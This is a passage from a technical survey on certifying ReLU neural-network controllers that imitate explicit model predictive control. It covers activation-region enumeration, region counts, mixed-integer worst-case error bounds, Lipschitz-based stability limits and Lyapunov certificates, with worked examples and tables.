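*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses these steps to search the whole input space. The program starts at one point, finds that point's pattern, and computes the formula and the inequalities. Most of the inequalities are redundant, so it then has to find the true facets. In the region from 1 to 1.2, for example, x ≤ 2 follows from x ≤ 1.2. It solves a linear program for each inequality to check whether the others imply it. A faster test, which encloses the region in a box, can remove up to 90% of the redundant ones first.

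Each remaining facet leads to a neighbouring region. The program gets that region's pattern by flipping the neurons that switch at the facet, and it queues any new pattern, as Arnström and Axehill's search does with active sets. This search finds every region because a chain of shared facets connects any two of them.

Sometimes the program must flip more than one neuron. In the example, both a and d switch at x = 2. If the program flipped only a, the new pattern would require x ≥ 2 because a is off and x ≤ 2 because d is on, leaving a single point. Vincent and Schwager proved a rule that avoids this. Neurons whose border does not coincide with the facet keep their state. For each of the others, the program recomputes the neuron's inequality on the far side and sets its state to match.

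With this rule, the program never has to compute a point just across a facet, which is the numerically unreliable part of the older explicit MPC methods. Those methods also have trouble with facets that border several neighbours, but for almost all choices of weights, each facet in a network has exactly one region on its far side, whose pattern differs in one neuron. Gaines and Bi (2026) rely on this property in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. Rounding remains a problem, so they loosen each inequality slightly while testing whether it is redundant.

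Other exact methods work through the network one layer at a time. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) first divides a bounded input set by the first layer's neurons, then subdivides each piece by the second layer's, and so on. It also handles convolutional layers, pooling and residual connections, all of which keep a network piecewise affine. The region-by-region search has the advantage that it can stop as soon as it finds a region with a forbidden output.

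Vincent and Schwager measured this advantage on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue collision warnings for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. One safety property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that violate the property, their program found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. For two networks that satisfy the property, the program had to search everything and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

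A simpler approach is to run the network at many sample points and collect the formulas that appear, as Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka propose. The resulting list cannot be the basis for a proof because, as Wei and colleagues point out, sampling can systematically miss small regions, particularly near decision boundaries.

### Invariant sets and regions of attraction from the list

Suppose a network describes the closed loop, so that x⁺ = Cx + d on each region. Vincent and Schwager then find a region of attraction without searching for a Lyapunov function:

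1. In every region, solve x = Cx + d. If the solution lies inside the region, the loop can rest there. It is a stable resting point if all eigenvalues of C have magnitude below one.
2. Around a stable point, build a small polyhedron that the loop never leaves and from which it converges. This is the seed.
3. Compute all states that reach the seed in one step, then all states that reach that larger set in one step, and continue.

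For the one-state plant from the earlier sections, the middle region, |x| ≤ 5/3, can serve as the seed. One step back gives |x| ≤ 2.22, two steps give |x| ≤ 2.69 and ten steps give |x| ≤ 4.46. The sets approach the true limit of 5 without reaching it. Each set is a valid region of attraction, so an engineer can stop at any point.

Vincent and Schwager applied region lists to three learned systems:

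| System | Inputs | Regions | Set computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 248 | region of attraction, up to 30 steps back |
| Model of a pendulum with a motor | 3 | 217 | control invariant set, 958 polyhedra |
| Taxiing aircraft steered by camera | 2 | 93,298 | two regions of attraction, 13,805 polyhedra |

The first two networks are learned models of plants and contain no controller. The oscillator model has two layers of 20 neurons. Chaining ten copies of it to look ten steps ahead produces a network with 33,946 regions. The model is one-to-one with a continuous inverse, so the states that lead into a connected set are also connected. The program therefore had to visit only 2,735 regions and finished in 1 minute instead of 16.

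For the pendulum, MPT used the 217 regions to search for a *control invariant set*, a set of states within which some permitted motor torque can always keep the pendulum. The calculation took ten hours and 61 steps. The resulting set has three separate pieces: one around the upright position, and one on each side where the motor can hold the pendulum away from the bottom but cannot lift it back up. No single convex shape, such as an ellipsoid, could describe such a set.

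Only the aircraft example has a learned controller in the loop. The controller steers from camera images, so the analysis combines it with one network that predicts the image from the aircraft's position and heading and another that models the aircraft's motion. Together they form a single ReLU network with two inputs, the sideways distance from the centreline and the heading error. Listing its regions took 44 hours. A search for a piecewise quadratic Lyapunov function would involve up to 93,298², or about 8.7 billion, pairs of regions. The backward calculation still gave useful regions after 51 steps. It also showed that the loop has two stable resting points and an unstable one, so the aircraft can settle at either stable point depending on where it starts. The guarantee applies to the learned image and motion models, so it holds for the real aircraft only to the extent that those models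 are accurate.

### How many regions there are

Each first-layer neuron of a network with two inputs switches along a straight line. Eight lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 pieces, because we start with one piece, each line adds one, and each of the 28 possible crossings between two lines adds another. Within each piece the first layer is affine, so the eight neurons of a second layer also switch along straight lines there and cut it into at most 37 smaller pieces. A third layer does the same to each of those, so three layers of eight neurons give at most 37³ = 50,653 regions. With a single input, a layer of n neurons cuts each piece into at most n + 1 smaller ones, and multiplying these numbers across layers bounds the total. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses this bound to check counts along lines. The four-neuron example could have up to 3 × 3 = 9 regions, but it has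 five.

How close networks come to 50,653 depends on their weights. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka quote a formula showing that well-chosen weights can reach at least 4² × 4² × 37 = 9,472 for networks of this size. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that before training, when the weights are still random, the average number of patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however the neurons are divided into layers. For 24 neurons and two inputs, that is 24² = 576. In their experiments the bound continued to hold during training, even on tasks they chose to produce many patterns.

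Gaines and Bi have since counted the regions of small trained networks exactly. They trained each network to sort points into three clusters, with five runs per size. The averages were:

| Inputs | One layer of 8 | Three layers of 8 | Upper bound for three layers of 8 | Four layers of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 275 | 50,653 | 2,128 |
| 3 | 93 | 1,807 | 804,357 | 54,900 |
| 4 | 163 | 9,341 | 4,330,747 | 624,000 |
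| 5 | 219 | 36,591 | 10,503,459 | 5,030,000 |

With two inputs, the three-layer networks have about half a percent of the regions the bound allows. Even so, each additional input multiplies the number of regions by 4 to 7 for these networks and by 8 to 26 for the larger ones. The biggest calculations took up to 12 hours on 32 processors.

In the same work, Gaines and Bi proved that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the width and depth. With two inputs and 24 neurons, a region therefore has at most four true facets on average, although the activation pattern gives 24 inequalities. The search takes more steps as the network grows, but each step stays simple.

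Because of that growth, they did not finish listing the regions of two networks trained on real data. One predicts house prices from eight inputs with a single layer of 128 neurons. They ended the search after 8 million regions. For a single layer, the counting argument for lines gives the exact number of regions for almost all weights. This network has about 1.5 trillion, so the search had covered roughly one region in 190,000. They stopped at the same number for an image classifier with two layers of 64 neurons, though they had reduced its input to ten features.

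Controllers for simulated robots have even more inputs. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) studies policies with 32 to 192 neurons on four movement tasks. One of the robots, HalfCheetah, has 17 inputs, and with that many inputs a single layer of 64 neurons has about two quadrillion regions. The paper counts exactly how many region borders the robot crosses on its path through state space, and does not try to list the regions.

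The number of borders along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% during training. This number was roughly proportional to the number of neurons and slightly higher in deeper networks. Cohan and colleagues had expected training to concentrate small regions where the robot spends its time, which would have allowed finer control, but they found that regions were similarly dense along paths of random actions. They also trained networks to imitate the finished policies. These networks crossed significantly fewer borders, and the number did not rise during training. However, their initial weights were chosen differently, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of the initial weights.

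A low count along one path helps explain that path but does not make the whole policy easy to check, because a disturbance can push the robot into regions that no recorded path has crossed.

### Writing an explicit MPC law as a network

A table can also be converted into a network. Karg and Lucia proved that ReLU networks can reproduce any explicit MPC law exactly. For a plant with n states, each command is the difference of two networks with n + 1 neurons per layer. The construction has four steps.

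1. Treat each command separately. Rescale the states to lie between 0 and 1, and shift the command so that it is never negative.
2. Split the law into γ(x) − η(x), where both functions are piecewise affine and convex, meaning that they only ever bend upwards. Such a split always exists, and a published algorithm computes it.
3. Write each convex function as the largest of its affine pieces. This works because a function that only bends upwards lies on or above the extension of every piece.
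4. Build the maximum one piece at a time, using max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q). In each layer, n neurons carry the state forward and the last one updates the running maximum.

A ReLU leaves the state unchanged because step 1 made it non-negative. The number of layers is at most the number of pieces. The width comes from *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width* (Hanin, 2017), which shows that n + 1 neurons per layer are enough to approximate any continuous convex function of n variables.

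The one-state law from the earlier sections can be written as u = max(1, 0.6x) − max(0, 0.6x + 1), which is another form of the two-neuron network given there.

Karg and Lucia illustrate the theorem with an oscillator that has two states and one command, all limited to ±1, and a horizon of one step. The cost does not penalize the next state, so the best command is zero unless that would make the next state break a limit. This gives five regions, a large one in the middle and one at each corner. Both convex functions have three pieces, so the theorem gives two networks, each with three layers of three neurons, for 18 neurons in all. Because the corner regions do not touch, a single layer of four neurons, one per corner, also reproduces the law exactly.

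The weights of the two networks came from training rather than from the construction. The networks were trained on 1,000 random states until the largest error fell below 0.001, and the result was treated as exact. In a proof, a small error is not the same as exactness, because the theorem guarantees that perfect weights exist but not that training will find them.

Other constructions avoid training. *YANNs* (2025) gives a five-layer network for any continuous piecewise affine function. The first three layers find the region that contains the input and the last two evaluate its formula, so the network is essentially the lookup table written as a network. For functions of two variables, *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) proves that two hidden layers are enough, with a number of neurons proportional to the number of pieces. More generally,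 any continuous piecewise affine function of n variables is a sum of maxima of n + 1 affine functions, each maximum with a plus or minus sign. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) uses this result to study how few layers are needed. If the width is unlimited, the necessary depth therefore depends on the number of states, not the number of regions.

None of these ensures that a small network can represent a large table. Li and You note that the size conditions for exact representation depend on the number of critical regions. The network size needed to approximate the law is a separate question.

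### Turning a network into an optimisation problem

Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka consider the opposite conversion. Every continuous piecewise affine function is a linear combination of the variables that solve some parametric linear program, with at most two variables per output. Their four-neuron network is the solution of this one, for x between 0 and 3:

minimise z₁ − z₂, subject to

z₁ ≥ −x, z₁ ≥ x − 2, z₁ ≥ 3.5x − 5,

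z₂ ≤ x, z₂ ≤ 1 − 0.5x, z₂ ≤ 5 − 2.5x,

with the output y = z₁ + z₂.

The minimisation lowers z₁ to the highest of its three lower limits, so z₁ is a convex function of x. It raises z₂ to the lowest of its upper limits, so z₂ is the negative of another convex function. At x = 1.1, z₁ = −0.9 and z₂ = 0.45, so y = −0.45, which equals 0.5x − 1.

In this sense every ReLU network is the explicit solution of an optimisation problem. Unlike an MPC problem, this one has no plant model, horizon or running cost, so its optimal value need not fall along the closed loop and cannot serve as the Lyapunov function that MPC provides. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka say that the general proof describes a procedure for the conversion, but that implementing it as an algorithm would be very hard or even impossible.

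### What a network's regions do not tell an engineer

A critical region has a physical meaning. For example, the valve might be fully open for the next two steps in one region and for the next three in its neighbour. An engineer who finds a surprising entry in the table can trace it to a limit, a penalty or a mistake in the model. An activation region only records which internal neurons are on. Two neighbouring regions may even have the same formula if the effects of the neuron that switches between them cancel out later in the network. Retraining changes the network's weights and so replaces the whole list.

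A network's gains, the slopes Kᵢ in the formulas, are also less orderly than those of explicit MPC. In explicit MPC, a gain can jump at a border because the command reaches its limit there, as when it changes from −0.6 to 0 in the one-state example. A network's gains can jump because of training noise. Karg and Lucia, for example, trained their networks to minimise the squared error of the command, which does not directly penalise a wrong slope.

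Suppose a network imitates the command −0.6x with an error that zigzags between −0.01 and 0.01, with slopes of 1 and −1. The gain then alternates between 0.4 and −1.6, and the single middle region of the original law becomes about 170 regions. If the error is zero at x = 0 and rising there, the closed loop near the target is x⁺ = 1.6x, which is unstable. The state still ends up within 0.025 of zero, because farther from zero the error is too small to stop the state from shrinking. A check of the region around the target would correctly find instability, even though the controller would work well enough for many purposes.

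Networks with a smooth activation, such as the hyperbolic tangent, a common alternative to ReLU, have no regions to list because their slope changes from point to point. Gaines and Bi expect that their results could extend to other piecewise linear activations, but see no immediate implications for smooth ones. The method of Wei and colleagues likewise covers ReLU and variants with two slopes, such as the leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative inputs. Engineers who want to use a region list in a proof therefore have to choose a piecewise affine activation before training.

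## Can a network inherit the guarantees of the controller it imitates?

A network that imitates a proven MPC inherits a weakened form of its guarantees if the two controllers' commands never differ by too much. The difference acts as a disturbance, and the original proof has enough margin to tolerate it. This approach requires a reliable bound on the difference, but not a list of the network's regions or a new Lyapunov function. A solver can compute that bound exactly for linear plants and networks with a few dozen neurons, while the worked examples for nonlinear plants still rely on estimates.

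### The error as a disturbance

Let e(x) be the network's command minus the MPC's command at the state x. The closed loop with the network is then

x⁺ = Ax + Bu_NN(x) = Ax + Bu_MPC(x) + Be(x).

This is the MPC's closed loop with an added disturbance Be(x) at every step. If the error e(x) never exceeds a bound ē, we can ignore how it depends on the state and prove the result for every error up to that size. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) is an early example of this approach and uses a statistical test to check whether the network stays within the bound.

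Suppose a network imitates the three-region law of the one-state example with an error of at most 0.1. We again use the distance from the target, V(x) = |x|, and check each region.

- For x between −5/3 and 5/3, the next state is 0.6x + e. Its distance from zero is at most 0.6|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.25.
- For x above 5/3, the next state is 1.2x − 1 + e. It is positive and at most 1.2x − 0.9, which is less than x when x is below 4.5.
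- For x below −5/3, the same holds by symmetry.

With the exact table, the state converged to zero from any starting point with |x| < 5. With the network, the proof covers only starting points with |x| < 4.5, and it guarantees only that the state approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.25 and stays there once inside. We cannot improve either number without knowing more about the error, because a constant error of 0.1 would hold the state at 0.25, and an error of 0.1 at x = 4.5 would hold it at 4.5.

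For a general bound ē, the proven starting set is |x| < 5 − 5ē and the final set is |x| ≤ 2.5ē. The limits of the two sets are equal at ē = 2/3, so this argument gives no guarantee for a network with a larger error.

The bound can be pessimistic. The network with weights of 0.58 instead of 0.6 has a worst-case error of 1/30, so the argument gives a starting set of |x| < 4.83 and a final set of |x| ≤ 0.083. This network actually brings the state to zero from any starting point with |x| < 5, because its error near the target is 0.02x, which vanishes at zero, and far from the target both controllers give the same full-strength command.

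To prove convergence to zero itself, we need the error to shrink along with the state. If e(0) = 0 and the error has a Lipschitz constant L, then |e(x)| is at most L|x|. The next state in the middle region is then at most (0.6 + L)|x| from zero, so the state converges if L is below 0.4. The 0.58 network meets this condition with L = 0.02, but the network with the zigzag error from the previous section has L = 1 and does not, and it is unstable at the target.

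A network may also output a command outside the permitted limits. The simplest remedy is to clip the command to the nearest limit. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) points out that clipping keeps the error within its bound, because the MPC's command already lies inside the limits.

### Finding the worst-case error

Running both controllers at many states gives only a lower bound on ē, since the worst state may lie between the samples. A mixed-integer program can find the true maximum because it can represent both controllers exactly.

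Take the first neuron of the two-neuron network, z = ReLU(0.6x + 1), for states between −5 and 5. Its input ranges from −2 to 4. We add a yes-or-no variable β, equal to 1 when the neuron is on, and four linear inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ 0.6x + 1, z ≤ 4β, z ≤ 0.6x + 1 + 2(1 − β).

If β = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = 0.6x + 1. If β = 0, the first and third force z = 0, and the second then requires 0.6x + 1 to be zero or negative. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the ReLU's output. The constants 4 and 2 come from the range of the neuron's input. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that tighter ranges can speed up the solver by letting it rule out more combinations early.

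The MPC law enters through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that define its critical regions. One yes-or-no variable per constraint encodes the choice between an active constraint and a multiplier of zero:

λᵢ ≤ Mβᵢ and slackᵢ ≤ M(1 − βᵢ).

The slack is the distance to the limit. If βᵢ = 1, the slack must be zero, and if βᵢ = 0, the multiplier must be zero. M is large enough not to restrict whichever of the two may be nonzero. The optimal command thus becomes a variable in the program, so we don't need to compute the table.

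The program then maximises the difference between the two commands over all permitted states. Each setting of the yes-or-no variables selects one activation pattern and one set of active constraints, so the solver in effect searches pairs of activation and critical regions. It uses *branch and bound* to avoid trying every pair. The solver first lets each β take fractional values, which gives an easy linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the error. It then fixes the variables one after another and drops any branch whose upper bound is below an error it has already found. When no branch remains, the largest error found is the maximum, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. For the 0.58 network, the program has four yes-or-no variables, two for neurons and two for constraints, and the maximum error is 1/30, at x = ±5/3.

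The solver also returns the state where the worst error occurs. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data before retraining.

### Two limits for linear plants

Fabiani and Goulart extend the argument to linear plants with any number of states. They assume an MPC that already stabilises the plant and use its optimal cost J as the Lyapunov function. Without an error, each step reduces J to at most γJ, for some γ below 1. An error of size ē can raise the next value by at most sL_J ē, where L_J is the Lipschitz constant of J and s accounts for the effect of the command on the plant. So

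J(x⁺) ≤ γJ(x) + sL_J ē.

From this they derive a limit on the worst-case error,

ζ = (ρ − γ)c / (sL_J).

Here c is the largest value for which the set J(x) ≤ c fits within the state constraints. The designer chooses ρ, the guaranteed rate of contraction, between γ and 1. A ρ near 1 allows a larger error but guarantees only slow convergence.

If ē is below ζ, every trajectory that starts in the set J(x) ≤ c converges to a smaller set J(x) ≤ b without violating the state constraints, and it cannot leave the smaller set once inside. The formulas allow b = cē/ζ, so if the error ē is a tenth of its limit ζ, b is a tenth of c.

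Exact convergence to the target requires a limit on the slope of the error as well. Close to the target no constraint is active and the MPC law is a single linear formula. If the powers of the closed-loop matrix there shrink at least as fast as ςλᵏ, with λ below 1, the Lipschitz constant of the error must stay below

ϑ = −λ ln λ / (s′ς),

where s′ again accounts for the effect of the command. When the final set also lies inside this linear region, the state converges exponentially to the target from everywhere in the original set. The network must output exactly zero at the target, because otherwise the plant cannot rest there.

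A second mixed-integer program computes the Lipschitz constant of the error. The error is the difference of two piecewise affine functions, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest difference between their gains at any state. Fabiani and Goulart find the MPC's gain without a table by holding the set of active constraints fixed, moving the state by one unit along each axis and taking the change in the command. They find the network's gain by multiplying its weight matrices, with the rows of switched-off neurons set to zero. They tested the MPC part alone on seven published control problems, and in six it was faster than computing the full table. For a problem with 729 regions, it took about 8 seconds, while computing the table took 118.

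They then applied both limits to rows of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight states and up to three commands. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons. The six cases gave these results:

| Case | Worst-case error | Limit ζ | Lipschitz constant of the error | Limit ϑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
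| D | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| F | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

All six networks meet the limit on the error, but C and F exceed the limit on the error's slope, so the proof guarantees only that they bring the system near the target. In simulations from 1,000 starting states, these two also performed almost exactly like the MPC, with a total cost about 0.001% higher. The limits are sufficient conditions, so a network that exceeds either may still be stable.

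Meeting the error limit ζ can mean very little by itself. The commands in these examples lie between −1 and 1, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 and would pass in cases A and B. The system would still be stable, because the dampers bring the masses to rest without control. But in case A, the final set would have about two thirds of the cost level of the starting set, so the guarantee would be almost meaningless. The ratio of the error to its limit is therefore more informative than whether the network passed. This ratio is about 0.1% in case A and 28% in case C.

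The limits are also less certain than the errors. Solvers computed the errors exactly, but Fabiani and Goulart estimated c and L_J numerically, and ζ depends on both.

### Building in the tolerance, or checking the cost directly

An engineer who plans to train a network can design the MPC with a chosen tolerance from the start. Schwan and colleagues did this for a DC-DC power converter, a circuit that turns one steady voltage into another. The converter has two states, a current and a voltage, and the controller sets the fraction of time a switch stays on.

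They used *tube MPC*, a standard robust design that plans for an idealised plant without disturbances and adds a linear correction to keep the real state within a fixed distance of the plan. The plan stays at least that far inside the limits, so the real state cannot cross them. Their tube MPC tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the command. They trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples from this controller, and the mixed-integer program found a worst-case error of 0.073. The network therefore respects all constraints and drives the state to a small set around the target from every state where the tube MPC works. The design can switch to a simple linear controller inside that set to remove the remaining offset.

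The tolerance requires tighter limits, which leave the plan less room. Schwan and colleagues therefore also developed a check for networks that imitate an ordinary MPC. It encodes the optimal cost at the current state and at the next state under the network, and searches for a state where the cost does not fall. A variant tests whether starting the plan with the network's command raises the plan's cost above the optimum by less than the running cost of that step, which is enough to make the optimal cost fall. Both checks lead to mixed-integer programs with quadratic objectives, which are usually harder to solve than linear ones.

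On the same converter, a network trained on an ordinary MPC had a worst-case error of 0.24, almost a quarter of the command's range. It occurred at 6.79 volts, close to the limit of 7. Both checks still succeeded, because an error matters only if it stops the cost from falling. But the checks prove convergence only from some neighbourhood of the target. The inner estimate of that neighbourhood was very conservative, and an outer estimate showed that the neighbourhood is smaller than the set of states where the MPC works. For the network that imitates the tube MPC, the set of starting states is known from the design.

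Schwan and colleagues compared their direct check with Fabiani and Goulart's limits on a *double integrator*, a model of a frictionless cart whose command changes its speed. For an MPC with a horizon of ten steps, an error below 0.1673 guarantees arrival near the target. Exact convergence requires an error below 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant of the error below 0.0436. The error limit is much stricter for exact convergence because the final set has to fit inside the small linear region, whose cost level is 1.1, compared with 180 for the starting set.

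Schwan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on 1,000 samples each. The larger networks met the limit of 0.1673, but none reached 0.0010, and the Lipschitz constants of their errors were generally orders of magnitude above 0.0436. The direct check still proved exact convergence for most networks, including small ones that did not meet the 0.1673 limit. It failed for networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attribute this failure to chance in training.

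This difference matters because an accurate network can still have steep pieces, as in the zigzag example. Fabiani and Goulart's slope limit accounts for the possibility that the steepest piece acts in the worst direction at every step, while the direct check uses the actual error at each state.

The time to compute the worst-case error grew exponentially with both the number of neurons per layer and the number of layers, since each neuron adds a yes-or-no variable. A longer horizon also made the program slower to solve, because it adds constraints. The number of states does not directly affect the number of yes-or-no variables. Computing the worst-case error was faster than checking the cost for small networks but slower for larger ones, although the cost checks are harder problems in theory. Schwan and colleagues recommend deeper networks over wider ones because they expect deeper networks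 to reach a given accuracy with fewer neurons, which would make the check faster.

### Covering the state space for nonlinear plants

With a nonlinear plant, the MPC law generally has no exact encoding of this kind. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, by Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, bounds the error from the training data instead. Suppose the network's error is at most ε_D at every training point, and the nearest training point to a state x is a distance d away. Between that point and x, the MPC's command changes by at most L_MPC d and the network's by at most L_NN d, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. The error at x is therefore at most

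ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)d.

If the MPC tolerates an error of ε, the training points have to lie close enough together that every state is within

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

of one of them. In the one-state example, take Lipschitz constants of 0.6 for both controllers, a training error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1. Then δ = 0.09/1.2 = 0.075, and 67 evenly spaced points cover the interval from −5 to 5. A grid with the same spacing in four dimensions would need 67⁴, or about 20 million.

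Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor. Its four states are concentrations that must each stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre, and its command is the concentration of one chemical in the feed. They designed the MPC to tolerate a command error of 0.05, a tenth of the command's range, along with a small outside disturbance.

The MPC allows for the error by tightening its state limits step by step. An error in the command shifts the next state slightly, and the plant's dynamics may enlarge that shift at each later step. By the ninth step, the margin this removes at both ends takes up about a quarter of the range allowed for each concentration. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, the margin grows to 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range by the end of a 30-step horizon. Alsmeier and colleagues chose that horizon as a compromise,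 since a longer one would tighten the limits even more.

With ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.1531 and L_NN = 3.5, the reactor needs δ = 0.0060, which gives a training set of 6,417,883 points. Solving the MPC problem takes 21 milliseconds per point on average, so computing all the commands on a single processor thread would take about 37 hours. The network is small, with three layers of 32 neurons. During training, Alsmeier and colleagues rescaled its weights whenever a bound on its Lipschitz constant rose above 3.5. The finished network had an error of at most 0.0014 on the training points, well below the planned 0.01.

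In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, neither the MPC nor the network violated a limit. The largest error was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the tolerance. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per command on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC.

The size of the training set depends on the slopes as well as the number of states. The drone has only two states, but it needed 1,231,052 points because its MPC law has an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 20 and its states cover a wide range. For a fixed δ, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of states.

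### How much of the reactor controller is certified?

The bound follows from the theorem if its conditions hold. For the reactor, several of those conditions rest on measurements.

Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law at 10,000 states by changing the state slightly and dividing the change in the command by the change in the state. This *finite-difference* method can miss a steeper piece between the sampled states, so their estimate of 3.1531 may be too low. Given the trained network's errors and slopes, the bound of 0.05 would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.58, about 45% above the estimate. This margin makes the result more believable but does not replace a proven bound on the constant.

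Alsmeier and colleagues also had to estimate the invariant set, the states that the reactor never leaves under the robust MPC, because the training points have to cover it. They used a grid with 21 values per concentration and kept 60,626 of the 194,481 grid points. Neighbouring grid points are 0.02 apart along each axis, more than three times δ, so the grid locates the boundary of the set less finely than the training points cover its interior. They estimated numerically how strongly the reactor responds to changes in its state and command, which determines how much the MPC tightens its limits.

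Even perfect coverage would not complete the proof, because the theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same neighbourhood as the state, a region where the optimal plan varies smoothly and has the same active constraints. The paper acknowledges that a dense set of points does not ensure this, because neighbourhoods can have any shape and size. The gap would be harmless for linear MPC, since the control law is continuous across region boundaries and one Lipschitz constant can cover all regions. A nonlinear MPC, however, can have two very different plans of equal cost, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, and its command may then jump between neighbouring states.

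The low training error is some evidence against large jumps in the reactor's law. A network with a slope of at most 3.5 could not fit points on both sides of a large jump, so such a jump would have caused a large training error. Training could still miss a small region that lies entirely between the training points.

The theorem about the closed loop also holds only with probability one. It assumes random disturbances with a continuous distribution, so that the state has zero probability of landing exactly on a boundary where the law is not smooth. Nobody has yet proved all the conditions for the reactor controller, so "certified" in the title describes the reasoning from the conditions to the guarantee.

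Other work on nonlinear plants faces similar difficulties. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the MPC's constraints to allow for a chosen error, but confirms only with a certain probability that the network's error stays within that limit. The controller in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) applies a safe fallback whenever the network's plan is infeasible.

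Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, bound the extra cost of the network's plan instead of the error in its command, so a large error is acceptable if it adds little cost. Their argument follows the shifted-plan proof for ordinary MPC, in which each step reduces the plan's cost by at least q‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target. If the network's plan respects all constraints and costs at most η‖x‖² + β more than the best plan, with η below q, this reduction outweighs the extra cost except near the target. The state then converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on β, and to the target itself if β is zero.

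The best cost of a nonlinear MPC has no simple formula, so the extra cost is hard to bound. Wang and colleagues combine branch and bound with random samples to get a bound that may fail for a small share of the states. They say that such a bound does not by itself prove stability. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* computes an exact worst-case gap in cost, but for solvers that stop before reaching the optimum.

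### Would it be easier to compute the table?

Schwan and colleagues themselves point out that mixed-integer verification scales worse in the worst case than computing explicit MPC. The computation for both grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but for verification it also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An engineer who has enough computing power to verify a network might therefore expect to be able to compute the exact table, which has no approximation error.

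The worst case is not what usually happens, because the solver can discard many regions at once whereas explicit MPC has to list every one. Fabiani and Goulart timed both on the six systems of masses and stopped each table computation after an hour:

| Case | Regions in the table | Time for the table | Time for the worst-case error | Time for the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,235 | 122 s | 13 s | 8 s |
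| B | 9,161 | 810 s | 225 s | 0.8 s |
| C | unfinished | over 3,600 s | 1,179 s | 278 s |
| D | unfinished | over 3,600 s | 825 s | 43 s |
| E | unfinished | over 3,600 s | 1,083 s | 36 s |
| F | unfinished | over 3,600 s | 2,126 s | 1,371 s |

The check finished in all six cases, but computing the table finished in only two. This answers the objection for plants of this size, though the trend is less encouraging for larger ones. Case B has one more command than case A and a network of almost the same size, yet computing the worst-case error took 17 times as long, while computing the table took less than 7 times as long. In case F, the two parts of the check together took 58 minutes.

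The comparison also depends on the software. It predates PDAQP, a much faster solver by Arnström and Axehill that might well be able to finish some of the unfinished tables. The times for the check exclude training, and an engineer has to repeat the check after every retraining, whereas the table for a given MPC only has to be computed once.

In the check's favour, the designer chooses the number of neurons, whereas the plant and its limits determine the number of critical regions. The solver can also stop as soon as its upper bound on the error falls below the tolerance, without finding the exact maximum. The check is finished before the machine runs, while a table has to fit in the machine's memory during operation. If the table fits, the designer can use the exact law and doesn't need the network. The check is therefore most useful when the table is too large to store or compute and the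 network is small enough for the solver to finish.

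## How is a learned controller certified when it imitates nothing already proven?

An MPC's optimal cost J can serve as its Lyapunov function, but a reinforcement-learning policy does not come with such a cost. Engineers therefore train a second neural network as the Lyapunov function, then use a program to try to prove that its value falls at every step. A list of the policy's regions would not be enough to certify it, because with a nonlinear plant the closed loop is not affine within each region. The method has given complete proofs for simulated plants with up to eight dimensions. In most of these cases, however, the engineers trained the controller to suit its certificate, so the results are weak evidence about policies trained without regard to a proof.

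### Training a controller and its certificate together

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, uses the term *proof rule* for the conditions that a certificate must meet. The rule for convergence, as in explicit MPC, is that V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step.

The design of the network can guarantee the first two conditions. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use the form

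V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖Mx‖₁,

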